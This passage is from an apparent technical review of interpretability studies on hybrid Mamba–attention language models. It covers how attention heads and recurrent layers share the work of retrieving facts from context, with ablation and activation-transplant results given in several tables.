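That cut-off is low. If two features are each active on 100 tokens, a score of 0.35 means they share about 52 of them. Even the best pair in the study scored only 0.41. Nagaraj and colleagues chose the cut-offs after seeing the range of scores, and they acknowledge that they had no baseline of randomly paired features. A baseline matters because two unrelated features would also score 0.35 if each was active on 52 percent of all tokens. The autoencoders also differed in size, with 12,288 features for Mamba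 and 32,768 for Pythia.

They also suggest that Mamba's limited memory forces it to combine unrelated bits of formatting, such as hyphens and the slashes in web addresses, into one feature. The evidence for this is a single pair of features, and Mamba's smaller autoencoder could also have caused the combining. Wang and colleagues' comparison is stronger evidence for shared features because it has baselines. Neither comparison includes a model with more than 170 million parameters or covers the features of the recurrent state.

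### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs from the architecture | Did it carry over? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vectors | a residual stream | yes, with smaller effects for some behaviours | Paulo and colleagues |
| State steering | a recurrent state | new for recurrent models; overlaps with ordinary steering | Paulo and colleagues |
| Tuned lens | a residual stream and an output matrix | yes | Paulo and colleagues |
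| Probes for hidden answers | a residual stream | yes, about as well as in a transformer | Paulo and colleagues |
| Transplants to locate facts | activations that one can replace | yes, but no part of the layer matches the role of feed-forward layers | Sharma and colleagues |
| Fact editing with ROME | a weight matrix | yes, best in the output matrix | Sharma and colleagues |
| Cutting a link between two tokens | a weight for each pair of tokens | only with hidden attention as a substitute, which leaves the convolution intact | Endy and colleagues |
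| Automatic circuit search | layer outputs that add up | yes, though people still have to interpret the circuit | Ensign and Garriga-Alonso |
| Feature comparison with sparse autoencoders | a residual stream | yes, in very small models | Wang and colleagues |

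## Where does a hybrid model look up a fact from its context?

A hybrid model retrieves specific items from its prompt mainly through a few heads in its attention layers. When researchers switch off those heads, the model can no longer repeat a number it has just read, but it keeps most of its general knowledge. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that switch off heads, which can show that a head is necessary for a task but not that it does the task alone. Some of these experiments suggest that recurrent layers also take part.

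Test scores were an early hint. *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling* (2025) compared models with 430 million parameters. Models that combined Mamba with attention scored on average 29.5 percent higher on recall than models with only Mamba or only sliding-window attention, but just 7.3 percent higher on commonsense reasoning.

### Induction heads and retrieval heads

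Researchers first looked for lookup heads in transformers. The best-known kind is the induction head, which completes a repeated pair of tokens by copying the second token from the pair's first occurrence. Barez and colleagues explain that induction heads appear suddenly during training, just as models get much better at learning from their prompts.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that transformers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters performed at chance on a synthetic prediction task when all their induction heads were set to zero. Removing the same number of other heads did little damage. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse without its induction heads but stayed above chance, so it probably had other ways of using the context.

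*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) builds on two further findings about transformers. Lieberum and colleagues (2023) found that some attention heads in a 70-billion-parameter model collect the content of each option in a multiple-choice question, and others pick the right letter. Wu and colleagues (2024) found that fewer than 5 percent of heads are critical for retrieval, and called them retrieval heads.

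### Gather and aggregate

Bick and colleagues argue that retrieval takes two kinds of head working one after the other. Suppose a question has four options, each on its own line, and the model has to answer with a letter. At the line break after each option, a gather head attends to that option's tokens and writes a summary. In a later layer, an aggregate head at the end of the prompt attends to the four line breaks, giving most weight to the one after the right option.

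They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer with 32 layers, using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They removed layers one at a time, starting with the last. Scores on six tests of knowledge and common sense fell steadily, but the MMLU score hardly changed until they reached layer 17. They then kept only the layers up to layer 17, with a single head in each of the last two. This pruned model still scored 66 percent on MMLU, although its knowledge score had dropped to 39 percent. Removing either of the two heads lowered its MMLU score to about 25 percent, the level of random guessing, but didn't change its knowledge score.

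The collapse was so complete partly because pruning had removed other heads that could evidently do some of the retrieval. Bick and colleagues tested the full model on a simpler task, in which the prompt lists pairs such as "scallops:84" and the model must give the value of one key. With 20 pairs, the model was right 85.6 percent of the time. Removing the gather head lowered this to 76 percent, and removing the aggregate head lowered it to 62 percent.

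The MMLU result also matters for reading benchmark scores after part of a model is removed, because the model may still store the answer but be unable to find its letter. Bick and colleagues disabled 20 retrieval heads in the full Llama model and tested it on a set of science questions in two ways. Its score fell from 54.9 to 47.3 percent when they compared the probabilities of the full answers, and from 84.3 to 49.3 percent when they asked the same questions as a conversation.

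### Why recurrent layers do this less sharply

Bick and colleagues found the same two steps in two attention-free models, Falcon-Mamba-7B and Llamba-8B (a Mamba-2 model trained to imitate Llama-3.1-8B). They restricted the hidden attention of the suspected heads so that gather heads could read only within an answer option and aggregate heads could read only the summaries. They report that this left MMLU accuracy unchanged.

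But the recurrent models needed more aggregate heads for a worse result. The pruned Llama needed only one to keep 98 percent of its score, while the pruned Llamba needed two to keep 95 percent and Falcon-Mamba needed four to keep 86 percent. The recurrent models' hidden attention maps were also smoother. Their gather heads picked up tokens from outside the option, and their aggregate heads read the tokens next to line breaks as well as the line breaks. Bick and colleagues attribute this to the recurrent state, which changes continuously and blurs the boundaries between segments.

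The formulas for the two kinds of layer suggest another reason. Suppose the query's match is 6 with the right summary and 3 with a wrong one. Softmax exponentiates the matches, so the right summary gets about 20 times as much weight ($e^{6-3}$). In a recurrent layer like Mamba-2, the weight is proportional to the match, so before any decay the right summary gets only twice as much. The recurrent layer can still learn keys that separate the summaries better, but softmax puts nearly all the weight on the best match even when its lead is modest.

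To test how much this matters, Bick and colleagues trained each Mamba-2 layer separately to imitate one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, then assembled the layers into a model. It scored 64 percent on the knowledge tests, close to Llama's 69, but only 33 percent on MMLU, against Llama's 67. They then put back one original layer at a time. Most replacements left the MMLU score unchanged or lowered it, but restoring layer 17 raised it to 50 percent, closing half the gap with Llama. Restoring only one head of that layer raised it to 44 percent.

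### How hybrids hand the second step to attention

Zamba2-7B is a hybrid with about six Mamba-2 layers for every attention layer. Bick and colleagues chose nine attention heads that seemed important for MMLU and zeroed the last row of each head's attention map. At the final position, the heads could then read nothing, but they worked normally at earlier positions. The MMLU score fell from 64.3 to 34.9 percent, while knowledge scores stayed at about 70 percent. The Mamba-2 layers were all intact, but the model could not make up for the missing aggregation. Any gathering the heads did at earlier positions continued, so the experiment doesn't show which layers do the gathering.

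Bick and colleagues also ranked heads by how much each mattered for the task with key-value pairs and disabled them in that order. The table gives scores in percent before and after they disabled 30 heads. In the third test, the model has to give facts stated on a web page.

| Model | Type | MMLU | Grade-school maths | Facts from web pages | Knowledge tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | transformer | 68.1 → 38.7 | 27.3 → 7.8 | 90.8 → 74.0 | 68.5 → 64.4 |
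| Zamba2-7B | hybrid | 65.1 → 54.0 | 60.5 → 18.4 | 91.7 → 43.7 | 70.6 → 67.3 |
| Llamba-8B | attention-free | 60.7 → 58.1 | not tested | 20.0 → 18.1 | 69.1 → 68.2 |

The hybrid, Zamba2, behaves much more like the transformer than like the attention-free model, Llamba. Disabling heads barely changed Llamba's scores, which Bick and colleagues attribute to retrieval being spread across many weak heads. Llamba's score on the web-page test was also already low, so it could not fall much. In Zamba2, Bick and colleagues disabled only attention heads, because they had already concluded that those heads were responsible for retrieval. Their results therefore don't show whether disabling the recurrent heads would have lowered Zamba2's scores by a similar amount.

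### Hiding a needle and removing attention

In *Contextual Sparsity as a Tool for Mechanistic Understanding of Retrieval*, Zani, Michalak and Abreu report that removing all attention from the hybrid model RecurrentGemma-2B made it fail completely to find a planted fact, although the general quality of its text suffered only modestly. Keeping two of its ten attention heads preserved nearly all of its retrieval.

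Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, extended this to RecurrentGemma-9B and Jamba-Mini-1.6. They hid a short piece of information, the needle, in a long irrelevant text and asked the model for it. They used 100 prompts, combining ten text lengths of up to 4,096 tokens with ten needle positions, and scored each answer out of five.

To decide which heads to keep, they measured how focused each head was. If $a_t$ is the weight a head gives to token $t$, its entropy is

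$$H=-\sum_t a_t\log_2 a_t .$$

A head's entropy is 0 bits if it puts all its weight on one token and 10 bits if it spreads its weight evenly over 1,024 tokens. Michalak and Abreu kept the $k$ heads with the lowest entropy and set the output of the others to zero, usually only while the model was writing its answer.

With no attention heads, all three models scored 0 percent. Repeating the text and the question in the prompt, which helps purely recurrent models, did not help. In Jamba, keeping 5 of the 32 heads in each attention layer, or about 15 percent, was enough for nearly perfect retrieval. This threshold is approximate, since the paper elsewhere describes Jamba's accuracy as dropping sharply at six heads. RecurrentGemma-9B lost accuracy more gradually and failed completely with two of its 16 heads left.

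The method chooses the 15 percent of heads while the model runs, so different heads may retrieve the fact on different prompts. Low entropy is an imperfect sign of retrieval, because a head that puts all its weight on an attention sink also has low entropy. A better selection method might need fewer heads.

How much general ability Jamba lost depended on the test. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks such as judging sentiment, its score fell 6.6 points with all attention heads removed and 9.1 points with five kept per layer. Michalak and Abreu take the larger drop with five heads as a sign that they had not always kept the right ones. On MMLU, the score fell about 42 points with no heads and 6 points with five per layer. Much of the 42-point drop may come from failing to find the answer's letter, as in the pruned Llama, rather than from losing knowledge.

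Michalak and Abreu also changed individual attention weights in RecurrentGemma-2B, separately while it processed the prompt and while it generated the answer. The unmodified model scored 50.3 percent. Setting its attention to the needle to zero only during the answer lowered the score to 3.7 percent. Restricting its attention to the needle during the answer raised the score to 85.7 percent, perhaps because the rest of the text no longer interfered. Giving every token of the needle the same weight also lowered the score to 3.7 percent, so the head has to weight those tokens differently.

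The model scored 68.8 percent when attention was switched off while it read the prompt but left intact while it answered. If this result holds up, the recurrent and feed-forward layers can process the text well enough for attention to be used only later. But this is hard to reconcile with another result for the same model. When Michalak and Abreu removed just a few attention heads during both reading and answering, its accuracy fell to 20 percent.

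### Finding the layer where the answer appears

In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen tested where in Qwen3.5-9B the lookup happens. They ran the model only up to a chosen layer and passed the result directly to its output matrix. Each prompt listed eight key-value pairs and asked for one value. They counted the highest-scoring of the eight values as the model's answer and rescaled the accuracy so that guessing gives 0 and the full model gives 1.

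Normalised retrieval accuracy stayed at 0 until the retained layers included layer 19, an attention layer, and then jumped to 0.67. Layer numbers start at 0, so this is the fifth of the model's eight attention layers. Scores on general knowledge tests rose gradually. With 24 of the 32 layers, the model had 0.94 of its retrieval accuracy but only 0.47 of its knowledge test performance.

A jump of this kind shows when the answer can first be decoded with the output matrix, which may be later than when the model retrieves it. Zeng and colleagues suggest this as one reason accuracy sometimes fluctuates after layer 19. But they have other evidence that the lookup happens at layer 19. In the full model, that layer directs 0.83 of its attention from the final position to the requested pair. They call such a layer a reader.

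Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, located the lookup without cutting off any layers. They used two-step questions, such as asking where the ball is when the prompt states that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden. At each layer in turn, they copied the final token's residual stream into a prompt with different facts and let the remaining layers run. Before the lookup, the copied stream carried "Alice", and the model looked up Alice's location in the new prompt, whereas after the lookup it carried "garden". The lookup happened at the layer where the result changed.

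In Nemotron-H, attention layers accounted for 95 percent of this change, although they make up only 4 of its 28 token mixers. This share fell to 86 percent when the task used ordinary objects, owners and places instead of arbitrary keys and numbers. Eight heads accounted for most of the effect at Nemotron-H's main lookup layer, while in Granite it was spread across more heads. This method replaces activations with ones the model itself produced, so the result does not depend on how a model behaves when parts are removed.

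### Moving the attention layers

In a released hybrid, the developers have already chosen where the attention layers go, so it is difficult to tell whether their position matters. *Probing Hybrid Language Models for In-Context Recall* describes hybrids with 340 million parameters that differ in where the attention layers are. Their position determined whether a model could recall items from its prompt, but ordinary language-modelling scores stayed about the same, so a developer who checked only those scores could miss a recall failure.

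The study also trained probes to read the correct item from the residual stream at every layer and token position. At the position where the model makes its prediction, the item became readable suddenly at a particular layer, and only in transformers and in hybrids that could recall. Transformers looked the item up at the end rather than carrying it forward through the positions in between. How closely hybrids followed this pattern depended on where the attention layer was placed.

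In both the small models and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-Hybrid, a few attention heads produced the sudden change. The researchers found some of these heads only by measuring what each head added to the answer's score, so counting the heads whose removal hurts a model can miss some of those involved.

*The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) reports a similar jump in eight-layer models trained from scratch to recall associations. Probes at the final position recovered the answer much better after the first attention layer, wherever that layer was placed. The attention layers could retrieve only pairs within their window, so the models had to look up more distant pairs some other way.

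### Keeping only the retrieval heads

If a few attention heads do most of the lookup, a hybrid should need no other attention heads. Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) tested this in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* by converting two small transformers into hybrids. They removed each head in turn, measured how much accuracy fell on the task with key-value pairs, and kept the heads whose removal lowered it most. They replaced the rest with recurrent heads and trained the result to imitate the original transformer.

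The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-1B, which has 512 attention heads. The last two columns compare the model's average score with the teacher's.

| Attention heads kept | Key-value task (%) | Facts from web pages (%) | Retrieval-heavy tests (% of teacher) | Knowledge tests (% of teacher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 27.7 | 49.2 | 101.4 |
| 5 | 90.0 | 66.0 | 88.3 | 100.1 |
| 10 | 99.0 | 71.1 | 95.0 | 101.3 |
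| 20 | 99.3 | 72.5 | 95.8 | 101.9 |
| 512 | 99.4 | 75.3 | 98.2 | 103.0 |

The Llama hybrid kept 10 heads, or 2 percent, and recovered 95 percent of its teacher's average score on retrieval-heavy tests. The hybrid made from Qwen2.5-1.5B recovered 96.4 percent. The Llama hybrid slightly outscored its teacher in mathematics and nearly matched it on the key-value task, which was also used to select the heads. On the other three tests, it reached only 90 to 92 percent of the teacher's score.

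The choice of heads mattered more than their number. Keeping all 128 heads of layers 1, 5, 9 and 13 recovered 89.3 percent of the teacher's retrieval score, less than the 10 selected heads did. Keeping layers 2, 6, 10 and 14 instead recovered 98.3 percent. Evenly spaced attention layers can therefore work well or badly, depending on whether they include the important heads.

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HydraHead*, reached a similar conclusion with Qwen3-1.7B. Within a layer, only a few heads contributed much to the right answer on a long-context retrieval task. They then built a model with attention only in selected heads and seven recurrent heads for each attention head. It matched the long-context performance of an ordinary hybrid with three recurrent layers per attention layer. They found the important heads mainly in deep layers, whereas Bick and colleagues also kept several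 in the first layer. This may be because Tan and colleagues measured what each head adds directly to the answer, which favours late heads, while removing heads also reveals early ones that prepare information for others.

Both results concern small transformers that researchers converted into hybrids. Bick and colleagues tested no model with more than 3 billion parameters, and caution that the task they used to select heads may miss some that are needed for multi-step lookups.

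### Losing recall through fine-tuning

A model that depends on a few attention layers for recall can lose that ability if further training changes them. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, fine-tuned hybrids on worked solutions to mathematics problems. The models got better at mathematical reasoning but worse at long-range recall. On one needle test with 256,000 tokens, HypeNet-9B's accuracy fell from 67.2 to 9.4 percent.

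Zhou and colleagues explain this by the distance over which training adjusts attention. In a worked solution, each step depends mostly on the step before. If one models this as a chain in which the next state depends only on the current one, the average size $g(\tau)$ of the training signal for two tokens $\tau$ positions apart has an upper limit that shrinks exponentially:

$$g(\tau)\le C\,e^{-\tau/W}.$$

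If $W$ were 100 tokens, the limit at 1,000 tokens would be less than 0.005 percent of its value at distance zero. A weak signal from distant tokens can do harm because an attention head uses the same query and key matrices at every distance. Changes that help with nearby tokens can therefore spoil its ability to find distant ones.

Zhou and colleagues' proposed repair tests this explanation. It restores the attention layers' query and key matrices from before fine-tuning and leaves everything else unchanged. In HypeNet-5B, this raised accuracy on a harder needle test at 256,000 tokens from 65.4 to 76.4 percent, and the model kept strong mathematical performance. So at least part of the loss came from which tokens the heads attended to, not from what they copied. The explanation is less certain than the repair's effect, because Zhou and colleagues also saw the training signal shrink with distance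 during pre-training, when models first acquire long-range recall.

### Learning a task from examples

A prompt can also contain a pattern to follow rather than a single item to find. After a few examples such as "France: Paris", a model continues "Japan:" with "Tokyo", which appears nowhere in the prompt. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) looked for the heads that carry the pattern. They averaged each head's output over prompts for one task and called the result a function vector. They then inserted this vector into prompts with scrambled examples and measured how much more likely the right answer became.

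In experiments on two hybrids, Zamba2-1.2B and the parallel hybrid Hymba-1.5B, the most effective vectors for tasks like naming capitals came mainly from attention heads. Adding these vectors to prompts without examples improved accuracy considerably, while adding vectors from the recurrent heads helped only slightly. So attention heads seem to have the larger role in this type of task too.

The pattern did not extend to all tasks or all recurrent models. When the model had to classify a passage, such as by sentiment, function vectors had less effect, and adding the recurrent ones made both hybrids perform worse. Among the attention-free models, function vectors worked in the original Mamba but had little effect in Mamba-2, although both can learn from examples. Wang, Tse and Zhu suspect that Mamba-2 learns from examples in some other way. A method that averages the output of single heads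 could easily fail to detect this.

### Do recurrent layers take part in the lookup?

Michalak and Abreu's removal experiments support the claim that hybrid models cannot retrieve without attention. They don't establish the stronger conclusion Michalak and Abreu draw, that retrieval depends exclusively on attention, because removing a recurrent layer can be just as damaging. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, removing only the first recurrent layer reduced retrieval accuracy to 5 percent or less in every model tested, with all the attention layers intact. Such a failure shows that the model needs a component for the lookup, but not that the component does the lookup alone. Recurrent layers supply, among other things, the query that attention uses to find the fact.

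The distilled hybrids of Bick and colleagues provide more direct evidence that attention heads and recurrent heads share the work of retrieval. In the Llama hybrid with 20 attention heads, the researchers removed the recurrent heads one by one. Most removals had little effect on the key-value task, but 5 of the 492 recurrent heads met the threshold for being crucial to retrieval, as did 11 of the 20 attention heads. The researchers also trained versions with the same 20 attention heads but a smaller recurrent state. Reducing the state size from 64 to 8 lowered accuracy on the key-value task from 99.3 to 90 percent, and reducing it to 4 lowered accuracy to 72.6 percent. The attention heads could still read every earlier position, so some of the information they needed must have passed through the recurrent state.

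Kale and colleagues found that some hybrids retrieve facts in the recurrent layers after the last attention layer. Changing a fact in the memory of those layers moved the answer towards the new fact.

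## What do recurrent layers do before attention looks something up?

An attention head computes its query and keys from the residual stream, and in a hybrid model most of the earlier layers that wrote to that stream are recurrent. Two studies from 2026 transplanted activations between prompts to examine what those layers contribute. Both found that recurrent layers help determine which item attention retrieves, though they tested this only on short lists of generated facts.

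### A dictionary with eight entries

The eight-pair prompts in *Who Asks, Who Answers* list entries such as "cherry=steel" and "mango=wood", followed by a question such as "What is the value of mango?" Zeng, Feng and Chen supplied the start of the reply, "The value of mango is", so the next token had to be the value. They tested Qwen3.5 with 0.8 and 9 billion parameters, which uses Gated DeltaNet, and Granite 4.0 with 1 and 7 billion, which uses Mamba-2. All four models answered at least 99 percent of these prompts correctly. The researchers also used two other formats, a bulleted list and one with the value first ("iron is the value of elder"), to check that the results didn't depend on the wording.

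Zeng and colleagues treated each unbroken run of recurrent layers as one block. Qwen3.5-9B has eight blocks of three layers, each followed by an attention layer. The reader, layer 19, comes straight after layers 16 to 18. Their removals and transplants changed only the output of the token mixers and left the feed-forward parts running.

### The first block keeps words apart

Removing the first block of Qwen3.5-9B lowered accuracy to 1 percent, but further tests suggest that the block has a much simpler role than storing the dictionary.

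In one test, Zeng and colleagues changed "apple=red" to "apple=yellow" and then, at the position of "yellow", restored the first block's original output for "red". The model answered "red" in 98 percent of cases. Exchanging the keys of two entries and restoring their original outputs worked equally often. But restoring only the original word's input vector, before any layer had run, worked every time. So the information the later layers needed was already in that vector.

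They also replaced the whole block with a linear map fitted to predict the block's output at each position from its input at that position. This map cannot move information between tokens, yet the model still answered every question correctly. They call the block Encode because, in this task, it passes on each token's identity in a form that later layers can use.

The Encode block does more than this on ordinary text. The table compares retrieval with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens.

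| First block of Qwen3.5-9B | Dictionary accuracy (%) | Perplexity on encyclopaedia text |
|---|---|---|
| intact | 100 | 10.6 |
| linear map for each token | 100 | 44.7 |
| token mixers set to zero | 0 | 1,059 |
| whole block removed | 0 | about 60,000 |

In the last two rows the model can barely predict text, so its failure to retrieve is little evidence of a specific problem with retrieval. Removing all the recurrent mixers does even more damage, raising the perplexity of Qwen3.5-0.8B from 7.6 to 268,337 in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*. Later layers have presumably learned to use vectors transformed by the early recurrent layers, so without that transformation they fail at any task.

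### The block before the reader forms the query

Suppose prompt A asks about "banana" and prompt B asks about "ginger", with the same dictionary in both. Zeng and colleagues ran prompt B but replaced one block's output at the final position with that block's output from prompt A. When they did this with the block just before the reader in Qwen3.5-9B, the model gave the value of "banana" in 99 percent of 100 pairs, and in 97 and 98 percent in the other two formats. The reader's attention also moved to the entry for "banana". Replacing any other single block's output had no effect, nor did replacing this block's output at the dictionary positions instead of the final position.

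They call this block Address. Qwen3.5-9B still answers correctly without it, because later layers can compensate. In both Qwen models, all three of the block's layers had to be transplanted from prompt A to change the answer, and transplanting any one alone never did. The work is more concentrated in the smaller Granite model, where transplanting layer 23 alone redirected 93 percent of answers.

The Address block writes to the final position, where the reader forms its query, and to the dictionary entries, where the reader forms its keys, so it might influence the reader through either. To separate the two effects, Zeng and colleagues ran the model with and without the block, then paired the query from one run with the keys from the other. They measured selectivity, the logarithm of the attention on the requested entry minus the average logarithm for the other entries. A selectivity of 5.45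 means that the requested entry gets $e^{5.45}\approx233$ times as much attention as a typical other entry.

| Query | Keys | Selectivity | Attention relative to a typical other entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| intact | intact | 5.45 | 233 times |
| without the Address block | intact | 1.36 | 4 times |
| intact | without the Address block | 4.80 | 122 times |

With the altered keys, the requested entry still received the most attention in every prompt, but with the altered query it did so in only about half. That is still well above the one in eight expected from guessing, so some information about the request must reach the final position by other routes.

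### The request is in the recurrent state

Zeng and colleagues then looked for where the Address block gets its information. They ran the model on both prompts up to the second-to-last token, copied the recurrent states of the block's three layers from prompt A into prompt B, and then ran the model on prompt B's final token. The model gave prompt A's answer in 99 percent of cases. Copying the states of the Encode block, or of the block just before Address, had no effect.

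The two prompts are identical up to the word in the question that names the key. A recurrent state depends only on the tokens so far, so the two states can differ only in what the layers wrote from that word onwards. The transplant therefore shows that the state held the request, but not whether it also held the dictionary, which was the same in both prompts.

As a control, Zeng and colleagues kept prompt B's states and replaced only the input that the Address block receives at the final position. This never redirected the answer, which rules out that earlier layers had already placed the full request there for the block to pass on. Earlier blocks do contribute, but they can substitute for one another. The Address block's output still redirected the answer when computed with any one of three earlier blocks removed, but not with all three removed.

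However, the state had to hold the request only briefly, because the key also appears in the supplied start of the reply, a few tokens before the model has to answer. The experiment doesn't show whether the state can hold a request over thousands of tokens, as it would have to when a user asks a question and then pastes in a long document.

A different swap suggests that the value comes from the attention layers. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, paired the KV cache from one context with the recurrent state from another, and the value in the answer came from the KV cache. This is compatible with Zeng and colleagues' result, because a recurrent state can determine which entry the model looks up without containing the entry's value.

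### Exchanging blocks between Qwen and Granite

Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and IBM's Granite 4.0 are independently trained model families with different update rules and different numbers of attention layers. Zeng and colleagues tested whether one family's Address block would work in the other. The two families represent information differently, so the researchers fitted linear maps to translate between the models' vectors, without changing either model's weights.

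They first transplanted only the block's output. The smaller Qwen model's output redirected the smaller Granite model in 98 percent of cases, and transplants in the opposite direction worked in 91 percent. For the larger pair, the figures were 99 and 83 percent. Transplants within one model succeeded in 92 to 100 percent of cases, so translating between models lost little.

A harder test replaced the receiving model's Address block with the other model's block, which then had to process the prompt itself. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

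| Block from → receiving model | Address block removed | Linear map instead | New block, mixers set to zero | New block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B → Granite-1B | 1 | 24 | 28 | 92 |
| Granite-1B → Qwen3.5-0.8B | 30 | 28 | 28 | 95 |
| Qwen3.5-9B → Granite-7B | 0 | 14 | 18 | 94 |
| Granite-7B → Qwen3.5-9B | 35 | 30 | 21 | 46 |

The two middle columns help check whether the fitted maps alone could restore retrieval. In the fourth column, the maps and the new block's feed-forward parts are present without the recurrence, and accuracy never exceeds 28 percent. In the first three rows, retrieval came back only when the new block could move information between tokens.

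The last row is much weaker. Zeng and colleagues cut Qwen3.5-9B off after layer 19 so that later attention layers couldn't compensate. Before any block was removed, this shortened model scored 75 percent. Removal lowered the score by 40 points, and the new block recovered a little over a quarter of that loss. Granite-7B reads the answer at two attention layers, 25 and 35, each with its own Address block in front. To fit both blocks into the single gap in Qwen, Zeng and colleagues ran them one after the other, without the attention layer that normally separates them. Either block alone did no better than removal. The weak recovery is to be expected if the second block depends on what attention layer 25 retrieves.

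The successful exchanges suggest that quite different recurrent layers learn a similar computation for identifying what a question is about. The scores cover only the dictionary task, though, so a model with a block from another model might do badly at everything else.

### A name or a position?

The transplants between dictionary prompts don't show whether the transplanted vector identifies an entry by its key or by its position. Both prompts listed the same entries in the same order, so "the entry for banana" and "the third entry" would have led to the same value.

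Transformers use both kinds of pointer. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied prompts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" A model could work out that pie is in the second clause and take the person from that clause, look for the clause that contains pie, or follow a pointer straight to "Ann". The researchers built pairs of prompts for which these three strategies give different answers, and transplanted the final token's vector from one prompt to the other. With 20 clauses, position determined a small Gemma model's answer near the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20 percent of its behaviour in the middle. Position can explain much more in shorter lists.

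Kale and colleagues adapted this design to hybrids and to the two-step questions of the previous section, where the model has to work out the key. The donor prompt asks where the ball is. The ball belongs to Alice, and the fact in row 14 is that she is in the office. The recipient prompt asks about a pen, which is in the bedroom. Among the recipient prompt's 17 facts, Alice is in the garden, Bob is in the kitchen and Carol is in the hall, and row 14 now contains the fact about Bob.

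Kale and colleagues copy the donor's final-token vector into the recipient at a chosen layer, then infer what the vector contained from which answer gains most.

| Content of the copied vector | Answer it favours |
|---|---|
| the donor's finished answer | office |
| the computed key, "Alice" | garden |
| a pointer to row 14 | kitchen |
| none of these | hall |

The recipient prompt gives no location for the ball's owner, so the model can't reach "garden" just because the vector contains "ball". The garden, kitchen and hall take turns in the last three roles across the prompts, so a model's general preference for one place can't produce the result. The actual prompts use codes and numbers instead of names and places. In one donor prompt, NOG leads to CFG and CFG leads to 39.

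A transplant can raise or lower the scores of all the answers together, so Kale and colleagues subtract the change for "hall" from each of the others. If $\Delta$ is the change in an answer's score, then

$$\text{key effect}=\Delta(\text{garden})-\Delta(\text{hall}),\qquad \text{position effect}=\Delta(\text{kitchen})-\Delta(\text{hall}),$$

and the effect for the donor's answer is $\Delta(\text{office})-\Delta(\text{hall})$. The scores are on a logarithmic scale, so an effect of 1 multiplies an answer's odds against "hall" by about 2.7.

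At the input to Nemotron-H's last attention layer, the key effect was 1.13 and the position effect 0.36, so the transplant multiplied the odds of "garden" by 3.1 and those of "kitchen" by 1.4. The effects in Granite were similar, at 1.07 and 0.25. In Qwen2.5-7B, a transformer, they were nearly equal, at 0.86 and 0.87. So the two hybrids mainly carried a name, with a weaker pointer to a row.

Individual cases varied a good deal around these averages. When the key and the row pointed to different places, the key's place ranked first among the seven possible answers in 39 percent of cases in Nemotron-H and 35 percent in Granite, compared with 14 percent by guessing. In another test, Kale and colleagues kept the donor vector the same and moved Alice to a different place in the recipient. The top answer moved with her in 86 percent of cases in Nemotron-H and 71 percent in Granite.

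### Where the key becomes an answer

When Kale and colleagues repeat the transplant at every layer, the key effect grows with depth until one layer, where it drops and the effect for the donor's answer jumps. In Nemotron-H, that is layer 40 in NVIDIA's numbering, the model's last attention layer.

Kale and colleagues ran this test on twelve models, including transformers and parallel hybrids, using two tasks for eleven of them and one task for the other. In all 23 cases, the key effect was largest at the input of the layer where the answer effect rose most. This match held in all nine model families. If the largest rise had fallen at random among the attention layers in the relevant stretch, they would have expected a match in about three. The peak is not always sharp. In Granite, the key effect was only 0.01 larger at the input of layer 35 than at the input of layer 33.

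In the four other sequential hybrids, attention layers accounted for 88 to 96 percent of the rise, similar to the 95 percent in Nemotron-H. These percentages cover only the conversion from key to answer, so they don't measure how much attention contributed to working out the key.

In the three hybrids where the last attention layer does the main conversion, the effect of the key disappears after that layer. Yet in all twelve models, a probe trained to choose among three possible keys still picked the right one after the conversion in 62 to 86 percent of cases. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that the remaining layers can still use the key.

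### How the key gets there

A transformer has attention in every layer, so it can fetch the intermediate item in one layer and use it as a query in the next. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025) describes this in small transformers trained on two-hop questions. The final token attends to the intermediate item, copies it, and uses the copy in the following layer to find the answer. In Nemotron-H, the probe first reads "Alice" at attention layer 29, and the main conversion happens at layer 40. The layers in between are all recurrent or feed-forward.

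Kale and colleagues tested whether the recurrent layers matter for this by using two donor prompts that differ in the key, Alice or Bob, but have the same answer in the same row. While running the Alice prompt, they replaced the final-token output of selected recurrent layers with those layers' output from the Bob prompt. They continued the run to the attention layer that does the main conversion, then transplanted the resulting vector into the recipient as before. If the selected layers carry the key, the model should switch from favouring Alice's place to favouring Bob's.

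They chose the layers that had raised the key effect most in a separate analysis and compared them with the same number of recurrent layers that had barely changed it. The table gives the key effect for each person as a percentage of the effect that person's own prompt produces.

| Model | Layers replaced | Alice's effect left | Bob's effect created | Alice's effect left, comparison layers | Bob's effect created, comparison layers |
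|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H-8B | 3 | 10 | 31 | 72 | 26 |
| Granite-4.0-H-Micro | 3 | 8 | 17 | 99 | 2 |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | 1 | 70 | 39 | 98 | 0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 4 | 30 | 51 | 100 | 2 |

The chosen layers clearly carried something the reader needed to find Alice's place. When the two donors shared the key and differed only in the answer, the same replacement left the effect intact, so the loss wasn't just general damage. The evidence that these layers carry a complete key is weaker, since replacing them created at most half of Bob's effect. In Nemotron-H, replacing the comparison layers created almost as much of it as replacing the chosen ones, so the key there seems to be spread over many recurrent layers.

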